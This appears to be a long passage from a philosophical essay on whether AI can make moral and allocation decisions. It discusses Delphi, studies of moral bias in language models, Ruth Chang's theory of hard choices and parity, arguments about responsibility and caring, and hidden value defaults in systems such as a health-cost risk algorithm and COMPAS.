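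This account of how people manage without principles also describes fairly well how a neural network learns. Developers give the network many examples with answers, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. Nobody writes down what the examples have in common. If good judgement follows a pattern too complicated to state, a network might still learn it.

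The best-known attempt to do this is Delphi, a system that predicts people's ethical judgements of everyday situations. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They took a language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, already trained on commonsense questions, and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), explains that some of these were not separate human verdicts, because software created them by reversing others. From "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", for example, the software also created "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi had to learn to reject.

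Delphi did quite well on cases where the same reason can count for an act in one context and against it in another. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The researchers also wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as the participants' verdicts, and it moved by the right amount in 74.5% of cases.

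In the main test, three crowdworkers checked each of Delphi's answers to 1,000 situations that were not in its training data, and the majority decided. They accepted 92.8% of the answers. GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples.

These results count against the view that only a person could follow context in this way. They are less informative about thick concepts. Delphi often uses these concepts in its answers, calling it "dangerous" to throw a metal ball and "rude" to throw a meatball. But for automatic scoring, the researchers sorted about 1,000 such phrases into positive and negative, so "rude" was scored as fully correct where the crowdworker had written "wrong".

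Whether a system like Delphi could refute uncodifiability depends on what counts as a rule. A trained network is a finite list of numbers and a fixed way of combining them, so in one sense it is a code. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers on both sides of the debate expect a moral principle to explain why acts are right or wrong without including irrelevant detail, and a list of 11 billion numbers doesn't do that. A network that always agreed with the experienced housing officer would show that a machine can reproduce judgement that nobody can state. Delphi was a long way from this, and its score came from situations drawn from the same collection as its training data, whereas McDowell's claim is about cases nobody has thought of yet.

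### Delphi's errors and how the researchers repaired them

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, including many unexpected cases. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 million okay and $15 billion wasteful. Users also got racist and sexist verdicts from it, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts too. In Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers give the example of running a red light, which being in a hurry should never excuse. The article adds harder cases, such as stealing money to feed hungry children, where the correct output is not obvious.

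To measure prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, but with about 6% of those about people's wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", Delphi disagreed with only 0.2% overall. Some of the errors may therefore have described how the world treats poor people rather than how it should treat them.

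To repair Delphi, the researchers retrained it with crowdworkers' answers to 78,131 queries from the public website, many about race and gender. This cut the 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid that checks Delphi's verdicts against ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on deliberately awkward queries and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. They took the idea for the hybrid from John Rawls, who held that ethics has to "work from both ends", using people's judgements and moral principles to correct each other.

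Jiang and colleagues had recommended learning from examples partly because it lets researchers "minimize the role of their own value commitments". But to repair the system once the examples turned out to contain prejudice, they had to decide which popular verdicts were prejudices. They did this by choosing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a yardstick and Gert's rules as a constraint. Most people would probably approve of both choices, but they were value judgements by the designers. The researchers accept that complete neutrality may not be possible.

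### The objections of Talat and colleagues

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that no improvement in accuracy would make a system like Delphi safe. One reason they give is that even a perfect model would only give the answers that a poll of its annotators would have given at the time. The annotators whose backgrounds are known were overwhelmingly white and American. Many of the situations in the training data came from Reddit, particularly from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

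They also object to averaging. Suppose 100 annotators judge the same act, and 60 call it okay while 40 call it wrong. Training of this kind minimises −(60 log *p* + 40 log(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives to "okay". The minimum is at *p* = 0.6, so the model learns the disagreement correctly. But a program that prints only the most likely verdict will print "okay" every time, and its users won't learn that 40 annotators called the act wrong.

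Averaging people's moral judgements can preserve their prejudices, because averaging removes errors only when people make them independently, and people tend to share prejudices. Talat and colleagues give the example of discrimination against Roma people, which most of the population supports in some parts of Europe. They reject the comparison between morality and a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the mean guess came very close to the truth, because the ox has a weight that someone can check. A believer in moral truths might not accept that reason, but should still worry about shared prejudices.

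Jiang and colleagues first presented Delphi as descriptive, a model of what people think and not of what is right. Talat and colleagues answer that any system which delivers a moral judgement on a new case is prescribing something. That is too strong as a general claim, because a program could print "Most of these annotators would call this rude", which is a description. Delphi, however, printed "it's rude", without attributing the judgement to anyone. In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues more carefully describe Delphi as a predictor of American participants' judgements that is not ready to be an authoritative guide. But better wording doesn't help when another program acts on the output, as in one of their own experiments, where Delphi chose which sentences went into computer-generated stories.

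Talat and colleagues' best argument is about accountability, and it would apply even if the system's verdicts were good. They call the method "populism without democracy" because it appeals to a majority that never debated the question and can't reconsider it. If a housing officer turns A down, A can ask why and challenge the answer. A can't do that with a crowdworker who once labelled queue-jumping rude and doesn't know that the label helped decide who got a flat.

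### Tests of later models

Delphi is now mainly of historical interest. People take their moral questions to general-purpose chatbots, which learn from far more text and can explain their answers. Researchers therefore now test these chatbots instead.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study measured how good the advice seemed to readers, who may rate a patient, well-organised answer higher even if its advice is no better.

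In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the participants. Where breaking a moral rule would produce a better outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing even when that causes more harm.

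A second experiment, with 474 participants, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might say "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet. The participants did not show this bias. Both biases appeared again in a third experiment, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The researchers then compared models before and after the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably came from that training. If so, the biases are not the public's, and the developers presumably did not intend them.

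Models also differ from one another. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models more than 10,000 posts from the Reddit forum that had supplied much of Delphi's material. Each model was moderately to highly consistent with itself, but the models often disagreed about who was to blame, and their verdicts differed substantially from those of the forum's users. The eight models that compared homeless households showed the same mix of consistency and disagreement.

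Newer systems have replaced the models in these studies and may lack some of their biases, but the tests still have the same limits. Prewitt (2024) argues in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* that asking people cannot establish that a machine makes better value judgements than they do, because their own judgements may be mistaken. Asking people who are supposedly wise has the same problem, because somebody has to judge who is wise.

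He also describes how a model's score could rise without any change to the model. Suppose a model matches 80% of the answers people would give on their own. If people start to consult it and adopt its view in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, it will match 90% of their answers.

Such measurements can expose contradictions and sensitivity to irrelevant wording without anyone first agreeing on the right answer, so Prewitt goes too far in concluding that they will never reveal anything worth taking seriously. For example, a model that advises against both reporting a colleague and keeping quiet has made a mistake on any view of loyalty and honesty.

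### Whose verdicts, and whether they are right

Suppose a council trains one program on its officers' past decisions and another on the votes of people on the waiting list. Each program matches 93% of its own group's verdicts on new cases. The first gives the flat to B because it learned from officers, who see medical reports every day, and the second gives it to A because it learned from people who know what nine years of waiting is like. Both programs have learned what their designers asked, so the council can't use the match rates to decide between them. When it picks a program, it is choosing between A's and B's claims, much as Newham did when it chose to go by dates.

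In some cases it hardly matters whose verdicts a program learned. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that moral systems have a good deal in common, and few people anywhere would praise someone for helping a friend spread fake news. The two housing programs would also give the same verdict on most applicants. But a council most needs a ranking when good claims compete, and in those cases the choice of whose verdicts the program learns is likely to decide the result.

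Even if a program's verdicts matched people's, they could still be wrong. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that the universal belief of one age can look absurd to the next, and give nineteenth-century justifications of slavery as an example. A program trained on the judgements of people who accepted those justifications could have matched nearly all their verdicts.

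## Hard choices, commitment and responsibility

Some philosophers think that even if a council had a program whose verdicts were as good as those of its wisest officer, something would still be missing. They give three independent reasons. First, people settle some choices by committing themselves to an option, which a machine cannot do on their behalf. Second, good judgement may require caring about what happens, and machines may not care about anything. Third, people who receive a life-changing decision may deserve a person who answers for it.

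### Parity and the small-improvement test

The argument from commitment starts with choices that more information doesn't seem to settle. In an example from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, a student during the Second World War must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Each option is better in some ways, and he can't say that either is better overall.

It is tempting to conclude that the options are equally good. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, uses a test to show why this doesn't follow. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the same test to the student:

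1. The student judges that neither joining nor staying is better.
2. Now suppose he learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. This makes joining better than it was before.
3. He still doesn't judge that joining, even with the improvement, is better than staying.
4. If joining and staying had been equally good, anything better than joining would also have been better than staying. The improved version of joining is not, so they were not equally good.
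5. Neither option is therefore better than the other, and they are not equal.

Someone choosing between two ten-pound notes would fail the test, because a penny added to one of them would settle the matter.

Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this relation parity, and adds it to the three that most people assume are the only possibilities: better, worse and equal. She explains it by saying that a difference in value can have a size and a direction. The difference between lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud has both, since it favours the sorbet. Lemon sorbet is tart and refreshing while apple pie is sweet and comforting, so there is a real difference between them, but it doesn't favour either. They are still comparable, because a generous slice of pie is clearly better than a thimbleful of sorbet.

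Parity is different from a tie. Sorbet is on a par with both plain apple pie and apple pie with cream, even though the pie is better with cream. A program that ranked all three desserts equally would lose the fact that cream improves the pie, while a strict ranking would add a preference for or against the sorbet that doesn't exist.

### Whether hard choices are only hard to know

Another explanation is that one option is better but people can't tell which. Someone who lifts two suitcases may be unable to tell which is heavier, and adding a coin to one won't help, but the suitcases still have definite weights. The student's judgements could follow the same pattern if he didn't know which option was better. Philosophers call this view epistemicism. *Parity versus Ignorance*, a paper in its defence, notes that philosophers often mention the view but rarely argue for it.

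Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons. Your own judgement more or less settles which dessert tastes better to you now, and you can make the improvement large enough to rule out a mistake. Her more serious example is a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, where the patient is the authority on which would hurt more. She also argues that people can be practically certain that neither of two options is better, just as they can be about having turned off the kitchen lights.

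The dessert example is persuasive, but it may not apply to the student, who has no special authority over how much his mother's happiness matters compared with the liberation of France. An epistemicist could also say that people know how each dessert tastes without being good at comparing the two pleasures. Wang calls epistemicism a minority position and rejects it without arguing against it.

If the epistemicists are right, one of the student's options is better, and a machine might conceivably find out which, although epistemicists tend to think that this kind of ignorance cannot be overcome. If Chang is right, neither option is better until the student commits himself, so a machine could not find a better one before then.

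### What a prediction of commitment leaves out

Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside a person's will, such as the mother's need for company, from will-based reasons, which come from the person's own commitment. When the given reasons are on a par, the student can commit to his mother's needs and thereby create a new reason to stay. He may then have most reason to stay, while another student in the same position who committed to the fight would have most reason to go. Chang also considers it rational for him to drift into one of the options, choosing it without committing to it, perhaps because it is easier.

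She accepts that a machine might predict what somebody will commit to. In a February 2025 talk, summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she argued that human and machine values would still differ unless the person committed. Suppose a program is given all the student's letters and predicts with 95% confidence that he will stay. Until he commits, he has no more reason to stay than to go, and an accurate forecast doesn't give him one. Similarly, a man may be certain that his girlfriend will accept his proposal, but they are not engaged until she does.

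In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in Cherwell, Chang compares relying on AI for such choices to letting well-meaning parents choose your career, spouse and city. The choices may not be bad, but you become the person your parents wanted. The comparison describes well what someone could lose, but it doesn't show that people should never hand over a hard choice. Chang also counts choices between desserts, haircuts and toaster ovens as hard, and if it is rational to drift into whatever haircut the hairdresser offers, it can hardly be irrational to take the one an app suggests. People can also commit afterwards, coming to stand behind a city that their parents or an app chose.

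Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices*, which draws on Chang, holds that whether to delegate a decision depends on its structure and the values involved, not on how much is at stake. But choosing between desserts has the same structure as the student's dilemma, and only the student's dilemma seems worth deciding for oneself. How much a choice shapes a life therefore has to count as well.

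The argument also depends on Chang's claim that commitments create reasons. A sceptic could say that by committing, the student only discovers which option he already cared about more. A good forecast would then have told him something about his reasons. Chang replies that committing is not a belief, a desire or a plan, and that it presupposes its own success, much as stipulating the meaning of a word does. But someone casting a spell also presupposes that it will work, so the comparison with stipulation doesn't support her reply enough.

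The account is harder to apply to public decisions. If A and B want the same flat, neither can settle who gets it by making a commitment. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that robots lack the power to create will-based reasons, and that it is uncertain whether designers or users can supply them for a machine that works on its own. A council could at least commit to putting sick children first and write that policy into its program, which would then apply the council's commitment without making one itself. Whether A should accept the result depends on the council's authority over A, which the theory of parity doesn't explain.

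AI may still help a person facing a hard choice. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that it can help people who commit to an option create new reasons for it. But if the values of the options do not determine the rational choice, AI's help does not change that.

### Why a score cannot show that a choice is hard

Wang asks whether an AI system could notice a hard choice. Wang calls options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equal, whether or not they are on a par. Chang uses the word more narrowly, for options that no common unit can measure. Wang argues that current AI agents have two problems. The Identification Problem is that they cannot tell incommensurable options from equal ones or from options where one is clearly preferred. The Resolution Problem is that even if they recognised a hard choice, they could only settle it arbitrarily.

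The Identification Problem comes from the two standard ways of pursuing several objectives at once. One is to give each objective a weight and add up the results, as the housing points scheme does. There, A and B tie when *w*, the points for each year of waiting, is exactly 40/7. If A had waited one day longer, the program would put A first. Any improvement, however small, breaks a tie between two scores, so no pair of scores can pass the small-improvement test. The program can output "A", "B" or "equal", but it has no output for a case where neither ranks above the other and the two are not equal.

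The other method is Pareto optimisation, which removes an option if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. The remaining options, called the Pareto set, would include both A and B, because A has waited longer and B has greater need. C, who has waited ten years, lives comfortably and needs nothing, would also remain, though few people would find it hard to choose between B and C. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, both of which a Pareto method would keep.

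A Pareto set doesn't distinguish hard choices from ties either. Wang describes a shopper comparing three apples and four oranges with one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle contains more of both fruits, so both are Pareto optimal whether the shopper is exactly indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable.

Wang thinks this limitation causes three problems. First, if several weightings of fairness and efficiency are acceptable and none is correct, a designer who has to enter a single weighting will misrepresent the values the system is supposed to follow, even if every expert agrees on those values. Second, people may distrust a decision-maker who never finds anything hard, just as they would wonder about Sartre's student if he had chosen without a qualm. Third, the same choice can have different explanations. If someone books a trip to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, a system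 that learns from the booking can't determine whether they preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it through deliberation.

Wang proposes an untested solution to the Identification Problem. The system would contain several scoring rules, each with slightly different acceptable weights, and would report a preference only when they all agreed. Suppose the council considers both five and six points a year acceptable. B wins at five and A wins at six, so the program reports a hard choice. If A had waited another month, the two rules would still disagree, as they should under the small-improvement test. If B's need earned 70 points instead of 60, both rules would put B first.

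This improves on a single score, but somebody has to decide which weights are acceptable. If the council had allowed only weights of three to five points a year, B would have won under every rule and the program would have reported an easy choice. The designer's values would then have determined the limits on the weight instead of the weight itself. Those limits are probably easier to defend than a single number, because people who disagree about *w* may agree that some weights are absurd.

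### Wang's criticisms of Chang

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices. She argues that the relation between the options in a hard choice never makes it permissible to flip a coin. Wang quotes her conclusion that a machine facing such a choice should "halt its processing and await human input".

Wang objects that Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI she means. Chang also assumes that machines that choose for people must recognise hard choices, although people have relied for decades on ordinary programs that can't. Wang adds that stopping to let a human decide is sometimes useless or dangerous. A self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to distribute small risks among road users, and it would be unsafe if it handed each one to its passenger. Wang also sees nothing wrong with flipping a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona.

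Wang also objects to defining hard choices for machines in terms of reasons. In Wang's view, no existing AI responds to reasons, even if it reliably does what reasons recommend, so Chang's definition sets a standard that machines could not meet on any choice, hard or easy. The objections about coins and cars seem right, but they narrow Chang's proposal without refuting it, since most career decisions, for example, can wait.

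### What language models change

Language models complicate both accounts. A chatbot asked about Lisbon and Barcelona can easily write that the choice is hard and explain which city is better in which respect. Wang replies that the chatbot isn't making a choice, because it has no objectives of its own about wine or architecture, and that it imitates a decision-maker by predicting text. Wang adds that training a chatbot towards several goals at once doesn't help, because the training uses a weighted score that fixes the trade-offs between the goals in advance.

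Checking how evenly the model's probabilities are split would not help either. A probability of 50% for each city could mean that the model lacks information, that it rates the cities equally, or that the choice is hard. Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but doubts that anyone could gather the data, because few people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

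This part of Wang's case is weaker than the part about scores. Someone could run the small-improvement test on a language model by asking it to compare two cities, making one slightly cheaper, and asking again. Wang would answer that behaviour alone can't separate incommensurability from uncertainty. But that is equally true of Sartre's student, whose friends can only observe what he does and says. If his explanations are evidence that he has recognised a hard choice, a model's explanations should be evidence too. They may be weaker evidence, because the model has read many human descriptions of hard choices and could be repeating them.

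### Changing one's own objectives

Wang uses "resolving" a hard choice to mean forming a preference where one had none, through deliberation and without learning new facts. People do this by reconsidering their ends and reordering their priorities. If the student deliberates and joins the Free French, he has remade himself, which he wouldn't have done by tossing a coin. An AI system would have to change its own objectives to do the same. Some systems already adjust the scores they learn from, but according to Wang they do so under higher-level rules that people designed for their own purposes.

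People also get their standards from others, such as parents and schools, so the contrast may be a matter of degree. Wang allows for such influences but thinks people usually don't revise their aims under a designer's authority.

It isn't obvious that machines should have this ability. A system that can change its objectives may change them in ways people would reject, and Wang notes that its decisions might become still harder to interpret. It would also be an odd way to keep out the designer's values. If a housing program deliberated about A and B and then gave waiting time more weight, the designer would no longer have chosen *w*, but neither would the council, A or B.

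Wang leaves open whether the system should resolve hard choices itself. There is some reason to let it do so when neither a human decision nor a random pick is suitable. A random pick also disconnects the decision from the decision-maker's internal states, which makes it harder to hold the decision-maker accountable. This concern matters only if machines can be accountable, and Wang says most philosophers doubt that they can.

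### The Parity Model project

Chang is trying to build systems that recognise parity. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, she leads a one-year project with the robotics researcher Nick Hawes, funded by a British government grant for AI safety. The team is working with simplified models. In one strand, a recruitment program applies criteria for judging candidates, and when two candidates are on a par it asks the hiring committee what matters most. The answer affects that appointment and how the program works from then on. In another strand, the team is developing an app that uses a language model to take people through the values in a personal choice and ask what they might commit to.

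The Faculty's page reports no results, and none had turned up elsewhere by October 2026, so it is still unknown whether a program can reliably distinguish hard choices from close ones. The recruitment program also raises a difficulty for Chang's theory. Once the committee has committed itself, the program applies that commitment to later candidates, whom the committee may never discuss. This is convenient, but it turns a commitment about two people into a value default for everyone considered afterwards.

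### Deciding, reckoning and caring

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, gave a different reason for keeping some decisions from machines. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding from choosing. The explanation of a robot's action goes back through the branches of its program to an instruction somebody gave it, whereas a person's explanation can end with "because I chose to". Weizenbaum thought that many people make decisions all day at work without choosing anything, and Newham's officers comparing dates would be an example. He accepted that computers might reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but objected that they would do so on a basis nobody should accept.

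His description of the robot fits a points scheme well but a trained network less well, because nobody told the network what to do in each case, although people chose its training. A determinist would add that the explanation of a person's action doesn't end with their choice either, since upbringing and biology shaped that choice. The remaining contrast is that a person can question the aims they were brought up with and sometimes reject them, which is close to what Wang means by resolving a hard choice.

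In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a related distinction between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is calculation, which computers do extremely well. Judgement, in his sense, is deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for acting well in it. He builds on the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn". Suppose the council's register lists a flat as empty, but a fire destroyed it last week. A program that only reckons will allocate the flat because the entry satisfies its rules. An officer who cares whether B's child has somewhere to sleep has a reason to wonder whether the register is right.

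Functionalists define a mental state by what it does rather than by what it is made of. Caring about a child leads people to notice threats to the child, check doubtful information, give up other things, and change course when their help isn't working. If a machine had states that did all this, a functionalist would say that it cared. On this view, Smith's objection applies to present machines but not to machines in general, and he does not claim that a machine could never have judgement.

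The functionalist reply does little to show that existing systems care. A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry about your daughter" has reproduced one small effect of caring. It would have to keep acting on the daughter's behalf, even when that required sacrifice, before a functionalist had much reason to think it cared. Many philosophers also deny that functional states are enough for caring. Wang, for example, holds that nothing can respond to a reason without intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things, and that no known AI has it.

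A council can use part of Smith's argument without settling this dispute. If people who care catch errors such as the burnt flat, the council can test whether a program catches them too. A program that doesn't care might do badly on that test, as might a tired officer. Anyone who thinks caring matters even when the program passes every test must believe that B is entitled to be cared about as well as to receive a sound decision.

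### Someone to bear the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that letting a machine make certain decisions would be a moral loss even if it reached the same conclusion as human experts. She is concerned with decisions such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, particularly where a judge or doctor already has duties to the person affected.

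Part of the loss falls on the person judged. Susienka uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents. She thinks it requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of the decision, which means endorsing it for this particular person while understanding what it will do to their life. This requirement applies even when the decision is correct, so having someone to blame for mistakes isn't enough. A judge who reads out a program's sentence without endorsing it has not met the requirement. Treating everyone alike by using the same program wouldn't help, since nobody would have shown any of them this respect.

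She doubts that AI could take over this role, because it lacks self-consciousness and the vulnerability that people share. Even a machine that could bear the weight would not have a doctor's relationship to a patient. She also objects that a statistical judgement concerns people who resemble the defendant in a few respects, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". That claim is too strong, because a doctor who learns that a treatment works for 90% of similar patients has learned something relevant to the patient being treated. Experienced judges also generalise from earlier cases. Her better point is that the doctor still has to decide whether this patient's differences from the others matter.

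Those who stop deciding also lose something. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's view that, in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to sentence people in person may come to think the punishment is too severe, and a juror may refuse to convict under an unjust law. If a program applies the law, nobody has to face these doubts. She also draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy weakens when people stop feeling responsible for their society. This argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. If it is right, bad laws will last longer if programs apply them instead of people, which researchers could in principle investigate.

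Susienka asks only who takes on the decision. Her claim therefore doesn't depend on whether people should decide because they can explain themselves, as is commonly argued, or machines should decide because they decide better. Cox (2026) offers a new reason to be sceptical of both arguments.

### Fallible and unjust deciders

An obvious objection is that many human deciders don't show the respect Susienka describes. A judge who jails a defendant out of prejudice has not recognised the defendant as an equal, and a judge with forty cases to hear in a morning may hardly notice each defendant. Susienka accepts part of this objection. She says that people who have suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer a machine, and that she doesn't mean to prevent them from having one. She also allows that AI may sometimes be the best option, provided that people are honest about what they are giving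 up. But she worries that turning to machines whenever people behave badly would mean no longer trying to make people behave better.

That worry is reasonable for a society planning its courts over decades, but it is little comfort to someone in court this week. Kleinberg et al. estimated that New York could have used an algorithm to jail far fewer defendants without more missed hearings. If that estimate is even half right, leaving the decision to unaided judges means jailing many people who could safely have gone home. Susienka sets this problem aside by assuming that machine and human reach the same verdict. The argument therefore shows that human involvement has some value, but not how many unnecessary days in jail that value could justify.

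It may be possible to have both, if a machine makes a recommendation and a person considers, endorses and communicates the decision. Susienka doubts that this would work in practice. Officials under pressure to be efficient seldom override a program, and she quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. Human oversight of algorithms has a poor record, which supports her doubt. An official with ten minutes for each case and real power to refuse might do better, but that would use up some of the savings that made the program attractive.

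Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, questions whether somebody should always carry this burden. He argues that it is sometimes good when nobody is fully responsible for what a machine does, and that autonomous machines have the advantage of making this possible. The argument has some force for a doctor who must repeatedly choose which of two patients gets the last bed. It is less attractive to the patient who doesn't get it, whose family may want to speak to someone who made the decision and is prepared to defend it.

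Susienka's argument also applies to decisions that involve no AI. When Newham gave a flat to the household that had waited longest, it followed a rule that a clerk could have applied with a paper list. No officer considered what the outcome would mean for that family and then endorsed it. If A and B deserve someone who bears the weight of the decision, Newham had already failed them before it bought any software. The councillors who adopted the rule had never heard of A or B, even if a defender of the scheme could say that they bore the weight when they adopted it.

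Susienka would let public debate settle which decisions need a human being, and expects these to be mainly decisions about liberty, health and relationships. Her argument does not limit whose values the decision follows. A housing officer could meet A, explain why six points a year was too few or too many in A's case, and take full responsibility for the result, while applying a number that somebody else had chosen.

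## Where a designer's values enter an automated decision

Unlike a housing points scheme, a system that learns from data often contains trade-offs that nobody wrote down. Designers introduce them through choices that the data don't determine: what a program should predict, how to check that it is fair, and how to combine the views of people who disagree.

### What makes a value default hidden

A trade-off is a hidden value default when it meets four conditions:

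1. The system applies it, so a different setting would change some decisions.
2. Somebody could have set it differently without getting any fact wrong.
3. The people affected did not choose it.
4. They cannot find out what it is.

The council's six points for each year of waiting meet all four conditions if A and B had no say in the number and can't discover it. If the council publishes the number, it is a disclosed policy, and B can at least complain about it to a councillor. If the council voted for five points and a programmer typed six, the program contains an error, which anyone can show from the council's minutes. If doctors in one part of town never send in their medical letters, sick applicants there look healthy and the data are biased. Better records would correct the bias, but even with perfect records the council would still have to decide whether a year of waiting should be worth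 five points or six.

A default can be hidden without anyone concealing it. The designer may not have noticed it, as in Nyrup and colleagues' example of the hospital program that neglects the seriously ill. It may also be hidden from only some people, since a hospital's managers may know what its software predicts while its patients don't know the software exists. Errors are the hardest thing to distinguish from defaults, because something is an error only in relation to what the designer was trying to do, and designers often haven't said what that was.

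### Choosing the target: health costs and health needs

A program that learns from past records needs a target, the recorded outcome it learns to predict. The records often don't contain what the designer cares about, so the designer picks a stand-in.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that American health systems use to select patients for "care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Health systems apply such programs to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program used each patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next, and it did not use race. Patients with scores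 above the 97th percentile qualified for care management automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

The scores were fair when judged by costs. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients at the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

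The discrepancy arose because the program predicted total medical spending, which its users treated as a measure of need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a program that predicted spending accurately would underrate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty in reaching appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

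They then trained three new programs on the same records, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. All three programs were reasonably good at predicting one another's targets. The largest difference was in total spending, where the patients ranked highest by the cost program accounted for 16.5%, compared with 12.1% for the program that predicted chronic conditions. A designer who looked only at accuracy would have had no strong reason to prefer one program.

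The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new target reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same patients, inputs and training process.

Researchers have classified this failure in different ways. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls it label bias, the use of a biased stand-in for the ideal target, and distinguishes it from bias that comes from a model's design. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* identifies the problem as the mismatch between need and cost, and notes that the program would have passed a conventional validity check because cost is easy to measure reliably.

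Both descriptions assume that the hospitals wanted to find the neediest patients. If so, predicting cost was a mistake. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management is also meant to save money, which makes future cost reasonable to predict. If saving money was the goal, the program was working properly, and it gave up some help for sick Black patients in exchange for savings. No patient had agreed to that trade-off. The hospitals may never have noticed that they had two goals, because sick patients are usually expensive to treat.

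Even if designers agree that need is the goal, they still have to decide what counts as need. A count of chronic conditions gives arthritis the same weight as kidney failure, so a patient with three mild conditions ranks above a patient with one that may be fatal. A target based on avoidable hospital stays might reverse that order. More data would help designers measure either target more accurately, but it wouldn't show which patient should come first.

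### Choosing a measure of fairness

The hospital program could pass one test of fairness and fail another because cost and health are different outcomes. Fairness tests can also conflict when everyone agrees on which outcome to use. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores that American courts use. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same proportion of Black and White defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

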